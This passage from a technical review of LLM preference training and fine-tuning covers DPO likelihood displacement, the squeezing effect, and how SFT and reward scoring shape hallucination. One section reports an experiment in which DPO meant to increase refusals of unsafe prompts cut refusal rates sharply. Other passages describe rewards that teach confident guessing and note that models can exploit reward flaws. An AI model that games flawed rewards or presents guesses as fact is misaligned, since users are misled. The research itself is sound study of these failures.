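In mathematics, neither set of solutions gave consistently better results. On the general tests, which differed from the training data, models trained on the wrong solutions scored an average of 12 points higher. Tian and colleagues attribute this to greater variety in the wrong solutions. The loss on those solutions fell more slowly over 20 passes through the data, which they take as a sign of less overfitting. These models also had higher entropy and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often, which suggests that their reasoning covered more alternatives before reaching an answer.

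But many of the solutions marked wrong may have been correct. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors, and it attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 in the mathematics data to either a wrong reference answer or a grading program that misread a correct answer. If these classifications are right, about 71 percent of the supposed mistakes in that data provide little evidence about learning from mistakes. The paper does not discuss what this means for its main result.

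Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment with MMLU questions, where Gemini attributed only 23 percent of the errors to the grading. Models trained on the wrong solutions still did better on the unfamiliar tests, but by only 2.0 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in planning and medicine. The sets of right and wrong solutions may also have differed in difficulty. Yang and colleagues used the same problems for both, and training on the right solutions gave clearly better results, at least on competition mathematics.

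There may be no need to choose between right and wrong solutions. When Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mix of right and wrong mathematics solutions, it scored 65.6 on the general tests, almost as high as with wrong solutions alone. The score rose to 67.3 when they gave more weight to solutions on which the loss was falling slowly.

### Wrong solutions that look right

A wrong solution can fail in obvious ways, such as stopping halfway or leaving out the final answer, and a model can learn to avoid these failures without getting better at mathematics. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning with a reversed reward to train a model to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Solutions received the highest reward if they had the correct format, reached a wrong answer and still scored well with two automatic judges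 of reasoning. The mistakes in these solutions were often false facts or misapplied theorems within an otherwise coherent argument.

Di and colleagues then used DPO to train three models that had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning. The preferred answers were each model's own right solutions, and the rejected ones were the convincing wrong solutions. For comparison, they also tried DPO with ordinary wrong solutions as the rejected answers, and SFT on wrong solutions. The table shows each model's average score on the seven benchmarks they report.

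| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| SFT on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| DPO against ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO against convincing wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Only the convincing wrong solutions improved all three models, by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points. Gains this small could be due to chance, though the losses with ordinary wrong solutions were larger, especially for the 3B model. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03 percent, which does not match these gains. With convincing wrong solutions, the 7B model improved from 85.7 to 90.4 on ARC-Challenge but fell from 39.9 to 36.4 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

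Zhu and colleagues also trained models against wrong solutions, but their setup differed in two ways that may explain why their results seem to conflict with those losses. They drew new solutions throughout training, while Di and colleagues used a fixed set of pairs. They also started from models that had not yet gone through this kind of reinforcement learning, whereas Di and colleagues' models had already learned from their own fresh mistakes.

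Near misses can still provide the clear gap in quality that Geng and colleagues found DPO needs. A convincing wrong solution can be very close to a right one in style and structure, but its answer is still wrong. That similarity leaves fewer of the shortcuts that Curci and colleagues found in pairs from two different models, although here too one model wrote all the rejected answers and another wrote all the preferred ones.

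The rejected answers need to be wrong for this training to help. In a separate test, Di and colleagues applied DPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without reinforcement learning first. When the rejected answers were convincing but wrong solutions, the model's average mathematics score rose from 33.3 to 34.5. Without the requirement that rejected solutions reach a wrong answer, the average fell to 27.0, because the model was also learning to avoid some correct solutions.

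## Where the probability goes when an answer is pushed down

A training step that makes one answer less likely must make others more likely, because the probabilities sum to one. The model improves if better answers gain probability. But the probability can instead go to whatever the model was already most likely to write, or to an answer that means the opposite of the preferred one. This is the main risk of training on contrasts, and it comes partly from how a language model converts scores into probabilities.

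### Pushing down a likely output and an unlikely one

Suppose a model has four possible outputs, A to D, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01. A negative gradient step is an SFT step in reverse. A step of size one against D therefore lowers D's score by 0.99, which is one minus its probability, and raises the scores of A, B and C by their own probabilities.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
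| Before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| After a step against D | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| After a step against A | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.011 |

The step against A makes all the other outputs more likely, but the step against D makes only A more likely. The scores of B and C also rise in the step against D, but D had very little probability to lose, so nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C.

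B and C lose probability because an output's probability depends on how its score compares with the others. After the step against D, A's higher score dominates the total, and an output's score has to rise by more than 0.46 for it to keep its share. After the step against A, the total shrinks, so D gains probability even though its score rises by only 0.01.

For small steps there is a general rule. If $y$ is the output that training pushes down, another output $i$ gains only if

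$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

The sum is close to one when the model is almost certain of a single output, and small when it spreads its probability over many outputs. Here it is 0.44, so when a step pushes down D, another output needs a probability above 0.43 to gain. When a step pushes down A, every other output gains. Fewer outputs gain when the model is more certain and when training pushes down a less likely output.

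### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025) named the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. For a simple classifier in which only the last layer learns, they proved that a training step against one output always lowers that output's probability and always raises that of the most likely alternative. If the model is nearly certain of that alternative, all other outputs become less likely.

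Language models are especially prone to this because they choose from tens of thousands of tokens, and only a few are plausible at any position. The push also gets stronger as its target becomes less likely. In the example, D's score falls by 0.99 and A's by only 0.40. DPO's weight on a pair fades only after the two log-probabilities have moved far apart.

This makes off-policy rejected answers riskier. A rejected answer written by a person or another model probably contains some tokens that the model being trained would rarely generate, like D, whereas most tokens in an answer it generated itself are likely ones, like A. This may partly explain why preference training works better with on-policy samples.

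DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, which can cancel the squeezing. If a pair prefers B to D, the combined step raises B's score by one, lowers D's by one and leaves the scores of A and C unchanged. The new probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.42, 0.48, 0.10 and 0.003, so B gains probability, mostly from A. But this cancellation requires both pushes to act after the same text. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren's doctoral thesis, gives the example of a preferred answer that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". The answers share only their first word, and once they diverge, the pushes act after different text.

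Ren tested whether squeezing still occurs with such pairs, using a tiny model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it. Training that only raised the probability of random sequences made the model's predictions more even, but when training also lowered the probability of other random sequences, the predictions became more concentrated. The increases were spread over many different tokens, while the decreases repeatedly moved probability to the few tokens that were already most likely.

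### Finding the missing probability

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the two answers, rephrased versions of them, answers to other prompts, and random strings of words.

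During DPO, the probabilities of all these answers eventually fell, including those of the preferred answers. The probabilities of the rejected answers fell faster, so the model still got better at telling the two apart. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred answer. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT, by comparison, raised the log-probability of the preferred answers from −130 to −90.

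A string of the most likely tokens may not be a good answer, or even a sentence. The thesis shows a degenerate output in which a model repeatedly thanks the user for using it. Concentrating probability on the most likely tokens makes this kind of repetition more likely. As the theory predicts, the decline was also faster when the models had more SFT before DPO. SFT on the preferred answers concentrates the model's predictions and leaves the rejected answers less likely, so DPO then pushes down answers that are more like D.

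The proposed remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely when DPO begins, which weakens the squeezing. In the experiments, other answers lost probability more slowly than they did without this change, and the most likely tokens gained less. The table shows how often two judge models rated the resulting answers above those of a model that had gone through the usual SFT.

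| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge (%) | Claude 3 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

Imitating the rejected answers made the model slightly worse at first, but it was better after DPO. The judges disagreed about how much better it was. The new SFT stage also used twice as many examples, which may account for some of the gain.

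### When the two answers are too alike

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that the preferred answer could lose most of its probability even when both answers were single tokens. The softmax example suggests that such pairs should be safe, because both pushes act after the same text and cancel for every other token. The prompts contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed. After a short round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt per run. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten prompts, and examples of tokens that gained probability.

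| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Similar tokens that gained | Different tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" | |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no" | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" | |
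| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure" | Maybe, No, Never |

Razin and colleagues, who coined the term likelihood displacement, call it harmless when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, as when "Yes" loses probability to the same word with a space in front. They call it harmful when those answers are much worse, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it say "Yes". In their tests, the harmful form appeared when the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings.

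Their explanation concerns the last layer of the model. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$ of its own, and its score is the inner product of the two. All tokens share $h$, so their scores cannot move independently, as they did in the softmax example. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which changes the score of every token in proportion to

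$$W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this can go wrong. Let "No" be $(2, 1)$, "Never" $(3, 0)$ and "Yes" $(-2, 1)$, where the first number measures how negative the word is. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(-1, 1)$. Moving $h$ by one unit of this difference changes the score of "Never" by −3, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +3. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as intended. But because "Never" is the more negative word, a step away from it towards "No" is also a step towards "Yes". If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, half a unit changes them to 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46. This example leaves out the changes that training makes to the token vectors themselves, which help the preferred word.

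For longer answers, the hidden vectors at every position matter. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors over the preferred answer and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the two answers are to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

The higher the score, the more probability the preferred answer should lose. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as numbers that training can adjust directly. It also sets the coefficients in the full formula to 1, where the researchers found them to be mostly positive.

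To test the score, they took five groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred answers lost, and in the lowest group the preferred answers gained probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses, so similar wording is a poor guide to the risk. A near miss, such as a convincing wrong solution, may read much like the right one without making the right one lose probability, provided the model represents the two differently.

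The basic score also rises with the length of the rejected answer, because a longer answer adds more inner products between hidden vectors, and these are nearly always positive. Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version to filter data.

### Training to refuse that made models comply

Harmful displacement also occurred in a realistic setting. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more of the unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or non-refusal. The researchers always ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties.

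After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Both models showed similar drops on new prompts. The training contained no examples meant to make the models more helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the result.

The likely cause is that both models already refused most of the requests. In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO pushed down one refusal in favour of a similar one. Probability shifted from refusals to compliant answers. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

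The models had written these answers themselves, so the danger is not limited to off-policy data, although the pairs became somewhat off-policy during training because Razin and colleagues did not replace them. Sampling from the model reduces squeezing because the rejected answers are ones the model was already likely to give, but it can also produce pairs that are nearly identical in meaning.

They compared two ways to prevent the damage. The first was to keep only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. The second was to keep all the pairs and add an SFT term on the preferred answers to the DPO loss. Both prevented the drop in the refusal rate, but filtering raised it more. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the drop back.

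Filtering discards most of the data, but it takes only one pass of the model over the dataset and leaves the loss unchanged. The pairs with high scores mostly contained two refusals or two non-refusals, so a developer might get much of the benefit by using the judge's labels to remove such pairs. An SFT term uses every pair, but it also trains the model to imitate all the preferred answers, including poor ones. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from various models caused no displacement.

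Similarity may also explain why Geng and colleagues' student got worse when they paired answers from Qwen 2.5 72B with answers from the 32B or 14B model, because strong models from one family may well write answers that the student represents similarly.

Many developers have improved chat models with DPO, which suggests that in ordinary conversation the displaced probability often goes to answers that are about as good. Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is usually harmful.

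### Limiting the downward push

Filtering changes the data, but researchers have also changed the loss. DPO's loss can always improve further by making the rejected answer less likely, whatever happens to the preferred one. In Bounded-DPO, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, limited how much this can help. They replaced the model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of that probability, with weight $\lambda$, and the reference model's. If $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the ratios of the preferred and rejected answers' current probabilities to their reference probabilities, the loss on a pair becomes

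$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho^+ - \beta \log(\lambda \rho^- + 1 - \lambda)\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture can never fall below half of the reference probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, pushing down the rejected answer can therefore add at most 0.07 to the margin, and any further improvement has to come from raising the preferred answer's probability. Under DPO, log-probability changes of −5 for the preferred answer and −8 for the rejected one gave the same loss as changes of +2 and −1, about 0.55. Under Bounded-DPO, the losses are 0.93 and 0.58. The loss starts at 0.69, so the first case now raises it. Cho and colleagues proved that when training on a single pair, the preferred answer keeps at least half of its original probability as long as the loss never rises.

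In the reported experiments, Bounded-DPO raised the preferred answers' probability, while DPO lowered it. Bounded-DPO's benchmark gains over DPO were modest. On IFEval, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 27.2 with Bounded-DPO and 25.3 with DPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO and 72.7 with DPO. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 30.0 with Bounded-DPO and 27.5 with DPO. Each result comes from a single training run.

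Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, traced the problem to the KL penalty used to derive DPO. If $t$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its reference probability, the penalty averages $t \log t$ over the reference model's answers. This function is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, rather than at $t = 1$, where the probability is unchanged. This is harmless when the penalty covers all answers, because a fall in some ratios forces others to rise.

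DPO, however, trains only on the answers in its dataset. Pipano and colleagues proved that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the RLHF problem in which the penalty covers only those answers. In that version, the penalty is smallest when every answer in the data, preferred or rejected, has dropped to 37 percent of its original probability. If some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as every answer in the data, then every optimal model keeps the answers in the data at or below 37 percent of their original probability.

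They therefore replaced $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)/t$ where DPO uses $\log t$. Pipano and colleagues argue that the factor $1/t$ strengthens the restraint on a preferred answer as it becomes less likely. The same factor may also make the method more stable by causing the pair's weight to fade much earlier than under DPO. Suppose the rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by six units and the preferred answer's has not changed. At $\beta = 0.01$, the margin is 24 under SquaredPO, so the pair has almost no further effect. Under DPO the margin is 0.06, and the pair keeps nearly its full weight.

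The method was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using pairs of Reddit post summaries. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with the starting model's.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO, win rate (%) | DPO, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 34.7 |

SquaredPO prevented the damage that long training caused under DPO, but it barely improved on the starting model, perhaps because the researchers used settings chosen for DPO. The preferred answers still lost probability, though less of it. Of the preferred answers whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.6 percent kept losing probability in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2 percent under SquaredPO. Displacement can be avoided only if the minimum is at $t = 1$ or above, but Pipano and colleagues did not prove that this condition is sufficient.

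### A few tokens account for much of the fall

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, looked at which tokens lose probability. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5. But in a typical answer, the largest drop for a single token was about 10, which made that token about 22,000 times less likely.

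This helps explain how a model can write better answers while the preferred answers become less probable. Suppose 199 tokens in an answer each gain 0.02 in log-probability and one token loses 10. The whole answer becomes about 400 times less likely, even though almost every token in it has become slightly more likely.

Im and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two answers steady:

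$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)^2$$

The bar marks a probability corrected for length by taking the geometric mean over the answer's tokens. If the rejected answer loses probability, the preferred one has to gain probability to keep the penalty at zero. The penalty applies to the pair as a whole, but its gradient is largest for the least likely tokens. When the pair's total probability falls, the penalty therefore acts mainly on those tokens and has little effect on most others.

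The table compares the method, N-DPO, with ordinary DPO and two other remedies after training on UltraFeedback. DPO-Positive, from 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred answer's probability drops below its original value. The first number is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the second is the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
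|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 / −2.8 | 21.7 / −3.3 | 9.0 / −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 / −1.0 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 9.9 / +0.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1 / +3.9 | 4.1 / +0.5 | 2.7 / −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 / +0.8 | 15.9 / +1.4 | 4.4 / +1.3 |

N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures for all three models. The penalty worked less well with SimPO, where it slightly lowered the win rates of Mistral and Llama. It raised OLMo's win rate from 5.2 to 8.7 percent, but OLMo lost 4.8 points on the other tests, compared with 0.7 under ordinary SimPO.

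The SFT term did far more harm here than in the refusal experiment. In that experiment, the preferred answers came from the model itself, while UltraFeedback's came from other models, many of them weaker than Llama 3.1. Pang and colleagues had already found that SFT on UltraFeedback's preferred answers ruined a Llama-3 8B model. N-DPO avoids this because it keeps the pair's total probability steady without always raising the preferred answer's probability.

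Bounded-DPO, SquaredPO and N-DPO address different parts of the problem, and it isn't clear how they compare. Their evaluations mostly measured instruction following, mathematics, summaries and general knowledge, where displacement is often harmless. A test on near-identical refusals would show more directly whether they prevent harmful displacement.

### What SFT raises by accident

SFT has no negative gradient, but it also changes the probabilities of answers that are not its targets. Ren and Sutherland tracked the same kinds of answers during SFT on the preferred ones. Rephrased versions, unrelated English sentences and the rejected answers all became more likely at first, then less likely. Similar answers depend on many of the same parameters, so raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the others. This effect weakens as the model learns the target, while the target's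 growing probability keeps reducing the share left for all other answers. Random strings of words, which have little in common with the target, became less likely from the start.

The preferred answers to other training prompts, however, kept becoming more likely as answers to the wrong question. Their probability rose both because they were similar to the correct answer and because SFT trained the model to produce them for their own prompts. A model can therefore become more likely to answer one question with phrases or facts it learned for another.

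The thesis suggests that this could cause one kind of hallucination. In its example, a user asks for scikit-learn code to calculate an F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy. The model imports a function called "fscore", perhaps because people use that name loosely in tutorials and forum posts, but the library has no such function. This link is still a hypothesis, because the experiments tracked the probabilities of mismatched answers rather than how often the models gave them.

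## Effects on factual accuracy

In Ren's example of a made-up function, the model may have learned a name in the wrong context. An older argument is that SFT can cause hallucinations even when every training answer is true and fits its question. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version in a public lecture on April 19, 2023. The lecture is available as a podcast in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

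### How true answers can teach guessing

The Decoder, a news site, reports that Schulman compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to get answers out of it. Suppose the SFT data pair the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, SFT reinforces the habit of answering from what it has learned. Suppose they also pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If that fact was missing from the pretraining data, SFT trains the model to name a film confidently when it lacks the information to answer.

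The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss makes this worse because its gradient is largest for unlikely tokens, so the unknown answer "Solo" produces a much larger gradient than the known answer "Sci-Fi".

SFT can also teach a model to withhold a correct answer, if the target is "I don't know" for a question the model could have answered. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, expects both withholding and fabrication when developers train a public model on a GPT model's answers, because the two models have learned different facts. The public model learns to make up answers to questions that only the GPT model could answer, and to decline questions that only the GPT model couldn't answer. Training on human annotators' answers causes the same problem, because annotators can't see which facts the model has learned.

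Goldberg also considers that the model might just memorize the answer "Solo", which would do no harm but wouldn't help with other questions. The harm comes from generalization, which is what developers want from fine-tuning.

Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made a more general version of the argument two years earlier. Behaviour cloning is another name for imitating demonstrations. A human demonstrator often acts on some information $h$ that the model lacks, so a model that imitates the human perfectly has to average over everything $h$ might be:

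$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\, P(h)$$

Sampling an answer $x$ from this distribution is the same as guessing $h$ and then answering as if the guess were an observed fact.

The loss favours guessing over admitting ignorance when the people being imitated know the answer. Suppose well-informed people always answer a question about someone's birthplace by naming the town, but for an obscure person, the model's training leaves ten towns equally likely. The expected loss is lowest, at 2.30, when the model gives each town a probability of 10 percent. If it gives "I don't know" a probability of 50 percent, each town's probability drops to 5 percent and the loss rises to 3.00. The best imitator therefore never answers "I don't know". Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since each town is right one time in ten, but every answer it writes names one town as a fact, and nine out of ten are wrong.

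Readers of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, SFT models seemed to hallucinate less than RLHF models. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model. The paper measured hallucination on tasks where the model had to keep to a text supplied by the user, and Goldberg expects SFT to work well on those tasks.

### What different scores teach a model to do

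Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem because it scores the answers the model actually gives. Whether it does so depends on the scores. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess is right, and let $s_{\text{right}}$, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ and $s_{\text{idk}}$ be the scores for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". As long as right answers score higher than wrong ones, guessing has the higher expected score when

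$$p > \frac{s_{\text{idk}} - s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The table shows this for a fact that the model has learned well ($p = 0.95$) and one that it has barely learned ($p = 0.10$).

| Right / wrong / "I don't know" | Expected score for answering, known fact | Expected score for answering, unknown fact | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | Answer both |
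| 1 / −1 / −1 | 0.90 | −0.80 | Answer both |
| 1 / −1 / 0 | 0.90 | −0.80 | Answer only the known one |
| 1 / −30 / 0 | −0.55 | −26.90 | Answer neither |

If a model is rewarded only for accuracy, guessing is the best policy whenever its confidence is above zero. Penalizing mistakes doesn't help if "I don't know" gets the same penalty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about theoretical work with Adam Kalai of OpenAI and others, Vempala argues that post-training encourages hallucination in this way. He proposes behavioural calibration, in which a model answers or abstains according to how likely it is to be right. The scoring has to set the confidence threshold for answering. If a right answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, a penalty of 1 for mistakes puts the threshold at 50 percent, and a penalty of 3 puts it at 75 percent.

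Preference pairs carry less information than numerical scores. A judge can rank a right answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer, but the ranking doesn't measure how much worse the wrong answer is. If a reward model learns equal gaps between the three, guessing has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" whenever the guess is more than 50 percent likely to be right, whether a mistake would be harmless or disastrous. Schulman named this as a weakness of OpenAI's reward models at the time. He added that human labellers often lack the information to check a claim and so reward what sounds right.

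Reinforcement learning cannot reinforce "I don't know" if the model never writes it. Schulman and Goldberg both suggest using SFT first to teach the model how to express doubt, then reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Gao agrees that rewards encourage calibration but warns that a model can exploit flaws in the reward. He also notes that the usual KL penalty limits useful changes in confidence as strongly as any other change.

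### Testing SFT on known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't know. They used Google's PaLM 2-S model and short questions generated from a database of facts, such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

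A fact counted as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, and 36 percent of the questions fell into this group. A fact was highly known if the most likely answer was right every time, maybe known if that answer was right only some of the time, and weakly known if it was never right but at least one random sample was.

Researchers fine-tuned a language model on datasets of equal size with different shares of facts the model did not already know, then tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance on a development set, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data barely changed its test accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the facts in the data, and its test accuracy was clearly lower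 the more unknown facts the data contained.

A simple linear equation described most of the variation in accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. The same pattern held for kinds of questions absent from the training data, such as who founded a company, but the coefficients were smaller (3.2 and −3.0).

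Gekhman and colleagues compared the categories by training models on one category at a time. The table shows accuracy in percent at the best stopping point and after 50 passes.

| Training facts | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known, best point | Highly known, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
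| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After long training on facts it didn't know, the model wrongly answered almost half of the questions it had previously answered reliably. Training on facts it was unsure of worked better than training on the facts it knew best, apparently because it improved the model's answers to other questions it was unsure of. The experiments covered only one model and only short answers.

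In a final test, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, compared with 43.0 percent when it answered everything. This gain came entirely from abstaining. As a share of all the questions, right answers fell from 43 to 36 percent and wrong answers fell from 57 to 22 percent. If abstaining scores zero, the change improves the total score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a right one.

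*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examined how fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions. According to Gekhman and colleagues' summary, the models mimic the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. A model trained to answer such questions with confident facts does the same with new ones, and is usually wrong, while a model trained to express doubt tends to express doubt. This is close to Schulman's prediction, and it explains why changing only the answers to unknown questions had such a large effect in the "I don't know" test.

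### Guessing or interference

Learning new facts might also cause hallucinations by damaging a model's knowledge of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the earlier experiment with Qwen and Llama models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, was also tested on other facts that it had reliably known. Its accuracy on these peaked at 93 percent, then fell to 78 percent as it learned the unknown facts. When trained only on known facts, it finished at 96 percent.

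To distinguish between the explanations, the researchers taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers reasoned that both kinds should do similar harm if the model were simply learning to answer without knowledge. But training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's score on facts it already knew by 39 points, while the same number of facts about places with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4.

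A smaller version of the experiment, with 10,000 facts, also replaced one or two tokens in each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers. The closer the model's representations of the new names were to those of real cities, the more it forgot.

| New names | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
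| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a vector $k$ for each place to a vector $u$ for each country. If it learns that place $j$ is in country $a$, the score of country $y$ for an old place $h$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\big(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar u)\big)\,\big(k_j \cdot k_h\big)$$

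where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average country vector under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece as well, in proportion to the overlap $k_j \cdot k_h$. A random identifier has little overlap with Milan, so it does little damage.

These results are strong evidence that interference destroys some of the model's knowledge, but they don't refute the argument about guessing. A model might learn to guess only about things that look like towns, and that habit would also spread further to similar names. The test questions covered only facts the model had known, so they couldn't show whether it had become more likely to guess about things it had never known.

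Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it forget old ones, and Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to prevent this. In the first, they trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and then continued supervised fine-tuning on all the facts with a KL penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. The model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty, and its accuracy on old facts fell by 2 points instead of about 15. In the second, they trained only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. This also protected the old facts, but it kept the model from learning new ones.

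In another experiment, which used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard SFT, 1.7 with the KL penalty and 0.9 with attention-only training. The model trained with the penalty also scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval than the one trained with standard SFT, at 52.3 percent against 50.5 percent. Some of the harm from SFT can therefore be avoided without training on rejected answers.

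### Pairs of more and less accurate answers

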